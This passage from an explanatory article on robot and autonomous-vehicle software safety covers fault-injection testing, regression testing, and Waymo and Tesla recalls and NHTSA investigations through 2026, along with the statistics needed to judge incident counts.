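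SLIM touched down 34 seconds after the engine failure, at about 1.4 metres per second. That was slower than the planned 1.8 to 2.8, but the lander's sideways speed and tilt were outside the permitted range. It came to rest with its engines pointing upwards and its solar panels facing away from the Sun. It still sent back its landing data and 257 images on battery power before the team switched it off with 12% of the charge left.

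Landing was the only safe way for SLIM to stop, so its software gave up a correct final position to reach the ground slowly. Its sensors still worked, and all 14 position fixes it had made from camera images during the descent were correct. SLIM therefore provides good evidence for planning how to carry on with fewer engines, but little evidence about landing with a wrong state estimate. Hakuto-R had a wrong altitude estimate and ran out of fuel about 5 km above the ground.

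### Testing the fallback

A fallback rarely runs in normal use, so it may get much less testing than the software it replaces. Engineers can make it run by injecting a fault, but a fault injected at a random time may miss the moment when it would be dangerous. Suppose the cart drives for 20 seconds, and a failed range finder is dangerous only in the last 0.1-second cycle before the switching distance. A randomly timed fault hits that cycle in 1 of 200 runs on average, so there is about a 61% chance that 100 runs all miss it. It is better to trigger the fault when the estimated distance reaches a chosen value, such as 2.5 m, and then repeat the run at 2.4 m, 2.3 m and so on.

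The engineer should also attack the fallback itself. For the cart, that could mean the following tests:

- Make the range finder read 0.5 m too long before the alarm, to find out whether the simple controller depends on the same wrong distance.
- Let the readings return to normal for 0.2 seconds during braking, then corrupt them again. The cart should keep braking.
- Overload the processor as the decision module is about to switch.
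- Switch to the backup computer in the middle of braking, with a wrong estimate in the stored record.
- Send the request for help to an operator who never answers.

Some of these tests are too dangerous to run first on a real robot. The Mars helicopter's designers used executable models to study the switch between computers before anyone had written the flight code. Engineers can inject the same faults in a simulator with the finished software, and later on the real hardware, to check whether the switch is still fast enough.

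Each test also has to continue after the robot first stops. In a simulated version of the Cruise collision, a test that ended when the car first came to a halt would have recorded a successful emergency stop. The car started to drag the pedestrian 0.05 seconds later. The test oracle should keep checking until the robot has stayed in a safe state for some time, and should fail the run if the robot moves again without confirming that its path is clear.

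## How failures in service are found and corrected

Some failures appear only after release, however careful the tests were. Correcting one takes several steps, and information can get lost at each. Someone has to notice the failure, recover a record of what the robot sensed and did, find the cause, and write a test that reproduces it. Engineers then change the software, rerun the old tests, update the fleet and watch for the failure to return.

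Road fleets provide the best public evidence, because companies in the United States must file a report with NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, when they recall a vehicle or its software over a safety defect. A software recall is mainly a formal notice, and the company often sends out the new version without calling in any cars.

### Noticing the failure

An execution monitor checks whether a car follows its plan, so it will not detect the error if the car's software wrongly plans to drive past a stopped school bus.

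Crashes are harder to miss than other failures, and NHTSA requires companies to report many of them. When a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near a California school on 23 January 2026, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. But a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone may never appear in a crash report.

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating how Waymo's cars behave around school buses. According to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA acted on a media report of a single incident, in which a car turned out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped bus near students getting off, and passed the bus's extended stop arm. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

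Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known event to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded in. Waymo's monitoring detected this, but the company only later recognised it as the first of a series. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The last car got the fix on 17 November, eight weeks after the first event. At two million miles a week, the fleet had driven about 16 million miles in that time.

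Waymo knew of 12 citations for illegally passing stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, alone counted 19 such passings. At least some Austin buses carry cameras that film cars passing the stop arm, so a city without such cameras would probably have recorded fewer.

### What the logs keep

Suppose the warehouse cart hits a pallet, and its log contains only the averaged distance that the planner received. That distance is 0.5 m too long, which could again be due to a bias or a delay. An engineer could tell the two apart with the raw readings and the time of each measurement.

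Raw camera and lidar data takes up a lot of space, so engineers often save it only around events that a program has flagged. If nobody notices a failure until a complaint arrives weeks later, the raw data may be gone.

Raw data such as video isn't enough to explain why a car drove past a school bus. NHTSA therefore asked Waymo for video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation to 30 seconds after, together with the car's planned paths and the movements it had predicted for other road users. It also asked for the exact software version and recordings of any help from remote staff.

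### Finding the cause and reproducing it

Waymo's cars have a feature that stops them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. It had been in the software for some time without causing trouble around school buses, until a new release in August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

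Waymo blames a change in prediction, not perception or mapping, for the bad planning decision. The cars were stopped or stopping for the bus when the mistake occurred, and Waymo says the cars' sensors remained fully functional.

A test for this failure should first fail on the old software, or the engineer can't know whether it reproduces the fault. If the old version fails in only 20% of runs, the new one needs to pass about 14 in a row before luck is an unlikely explanation. The test also has to continue after the car first stops, as it would for the Cruise collision.

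A test that copies an incident too closely can miss similar failures. An exact reconstruction of the event of 22 September covers only one street, one bus and one approach at 5 mph. A software change that delays the car's decision by a few seconds might pass that test but fail when a bus waits longer. Better tests vary the direction of approach, the number of lanes, how long the bus stands, and whether other drivers pass it. Replaying the log is no substitute, because the recorded bus can't react to the new software.

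### Choosing which old tests to rerun

*Regression testing* means rerunning earlier tests after a change to check whether it broke anything that used to work. Rerunning every test can take too long if the tests need a detailed simulator or real hardware. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (Jiang, Sun and Zheng, 2025) reviews 122 studies on ways to reduce this work. *Selection* picks the tests that the change could affect, *prioritisation* runs the tests most likely to reveal a fault first, and *minimisation* removes tests that duplicate others. However, 88 of the 122 studies cover traditional software testing, and it isn't clear how well their methods work on robots.

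Developers of ordinary software commonly record which parts of the code each test runs, then rerun the tests that use a changed part. This assumes that a change has only local effects. Jiang and colleagues point out that in a robot, the effects of a small change can spread through perception, planning and control.

Suppose an engineer makes the cart brake earlier by averaging its last two range readings instead of its last four. This cuts the age of the average from 0.15 to 0.05 seconds, and the braking tests all pass. But a separate docking program lifts a box only if two successive averages differ by less than 0.1 m. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, a stationary cart now fails that check about once in six attempts, up from about once in 200. The docking program's code hasn't changed, so a tool that selects tests only for changed code would skip its tests.

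The engineer could instead trace the messages and select the tests for every program that uses the averaged distance, directly or through other programs' output. This would include the docking tests. On many robots, though, almost every program depends in some way on perception, so this may select nearly all the tests. In that case, the engineer can run the tests for the most dangerous failures first, then a random sample of the rest.

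Tests can fail by chance, which makes it harder to tell whether a change caused a failure. If each of 200 tests fails at random in 1% of runs, at least one will fail in about 87% of runs of the full set, even if the change is harmless. The engineer therefore has to compare failure rates between the old and new versions.

The school-bus failure fits this pattern, since a change to prediction triggered an older feature elsewhere. The fix could also have side effects, because it puts staying still for a school bus ahead of getting out of another vehicle's way. Engineers should therefore rerun the tests in which the car really is blocking an ambulance, including some with a school bus nearby.

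### School buses after the update

Waymo sent out the fix in stages between 5 and 17 November 2025. A staged release limits the damage if the fix is faulty, but it leaves some cars on the old version for longer. A report of a passing during those 12 days is hard to interpret without the car's software version.

In a letter described by The Robot Report, the Austin school district says that five of its 19 school-bus incidents happened after Waymo had assured it that the software was updated. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) places all 19 after the update, which doesn't match the letter. Waymo filed the software recall on 10 December. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in a statement to NPR that high safety standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better" (*Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*).

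A later incident had a different immediate cause. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

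The recall remedy addressed cases where a car wrongly classifies itself as being in the way, so it would not have prevented this failure. A regression test in which a simulated assistant always gives the right answer would not have prevented it either. Engineers can inject wrong answers and check whether the car still stays behind a stop arm that its own cameras detect.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query* covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a recall's remedy worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the incidents it identified happened after November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. It is too early to say that the original fix failed, because the query is also meant to establish what caused the incidents, and some of the later ones may have had other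 causes, like the one in January.

Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. According to Wilson, the company also argues that recall procedures don't suit software that changes so often. It has declined requests to keep its cars away from schools when students arrive and leave.

Recall dates can be a poor guide to when vehicles had a fault. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed in May, covers only software versions older than the one released in November 2024.

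### Construction zones and closed lanes

On two days in April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve how the cars detect and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

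Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons for the failure. The cars may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is a planning error and the second is broadly a perception error, but Waymo doesn't say whether poor sensor data contributed to the second.

In the first version of the filing, from 17 June, Waymo promised only general improvements. In the July version, Waymo reports that the new software recognises construction zones better and gives them more weight against other hazards. The software also slows the car if it might be in a construction zone, as a fallback for when it recognises the zone too late. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and to let remote staff help more. Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June, and all the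 cars had the update by 29 June. According to The Washington Times (2026), Waymo told CNBC that it had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and notified regulators itself.

The problem came back in the autumn. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, cites a November filing that lists eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed with cones. The filing describes the defect as improperly recognising and failing to avoid closed lanes, which again points to perception and planning. Unlike the June recall, the filing also covers Waymo's newer, sixth-generation system, so some of the eight incidents may not be failures of the June remedy.

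California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed lanes, and Waymo was still developing a remedy at the end of November. The other concerns cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals, a problem Waymo had already fixed. Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and calls the recalls "standard steps" in its approach to safety.

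A recall in May 2026 covered cars that could detect a danger but not respond strongly enough. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads might slow down but not stop for a lane that looked too flooded to cross. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on driving and updated the maps, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). The map update doesn't mean that a map error caused the problem.

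| Recall | Waymo's explanation | Type of error | Status of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Car wrongly concluded that it was blocking a priority vehicle | Prediction, then planning | Installed by 17 November 2025, now under review by NHTSA |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | Car detected possible flooding but might only slow down | Planning | Interim limits and map updates in May 2026 |
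| Construction zones, June 2026 | Car put other hazards first, failed to recognise the zone, or both | Planning, perception or both | Installed by 29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Car failed to recognise and avoid closed lanes | Perception and planning | In development on 30 November 2026, with freeway trips suspended |

The third column is partly an interpretation, because Waymo doesn't sort its explanations this way. Waymo doesn't blame a noisy or broken sensor in any of them.

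Restrictions such as the freeway suspension protect people immediately. But while they are in place, weeks without an incident don't show whether the software has improved, because a car that never uses the freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns impaired sensors. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. When glare, fog or dust blinds the cameras, the car has to detect this and warn the driver in time to take over. Tesla developed a monitor for this, the *degradation detection system*, when it began to phase out radar in 2021.

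NHTSA opened its investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 and has identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) finds that, in the crashes reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In some of these crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

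Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, so it may not prevent most such crashes even if it works as intended.

In March 2026, NHTSA raised the investigation to an *engineering analysis*, a more detailed stage. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The latest public step is a 2 July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (NHTSA, 2026), which gave Tesla until 12 August to answer. NHTSA still calls the defect "alleged".

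The letter includes questions about how long the monitor takes to recognise poor visibility and then alert the driver, and how often it is right and wrong. Other questions cover what Tesla changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards, and a 2024 update that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Even when a monitor correctly detects a blinded camera, it can fail because the driver doesn't notice the warning.

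Tesla said publicly in April 2025 that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the tests behind this claim and for its assessment of whether the technique would have helped in each of the nine crashes.

### What incident counts can establish

A single incident after an update shows that the failure can still happen, but not that it has the same cause or that the update had no effect.

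Incident counts are little help in estimating failure rates without *exposure data*, the number of chances the robot had to fail. NHTSA found that most of the school-bus incidents came after the fix, but the period after the fix was much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and some 36 school weeks followed before NHTSA opened its query. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second. Most would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate fell by about 60%. If the rate had not changed, there would have been 80 incidents in the second period, and most would still have come after the fix. The actual total isn't public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

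The right measure of exposure depends on the failure. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is far more useful than miles driven for assessing failures around school buses. It asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode. NHTSA could use that to calculate a crash rate per mile, but not per mile in fog or glare, where the monitor matters.

Incidents also come in clusters. Waymo's 13 construction-zone events in April and May happened on three days, with seven events on one day. Several cars may have made the same mistake at the same closure, so the number of different closures would be a better basis for comparison than the number of events.

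Missing reports can distort a count further. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Public federal crash records can also have parts blacked out, and Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much anyone can learn from them. Those records list a system as engaged, but that doesn't establish that the system caused the crash.

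The same caution applies to Waymo's months without a citation. They include the summer holidays, and a citation requires a camera or a police officer to record the car. If cars with the old software had illegally passed one stopped bus in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the new rate is lower. Showing that the rate had fallen to a tenth of the old one would take about 30,000. Waymo could make its case much stronger by publishing how many stopped buses its cars have met since March, and how it checks for violations that nobody cited.
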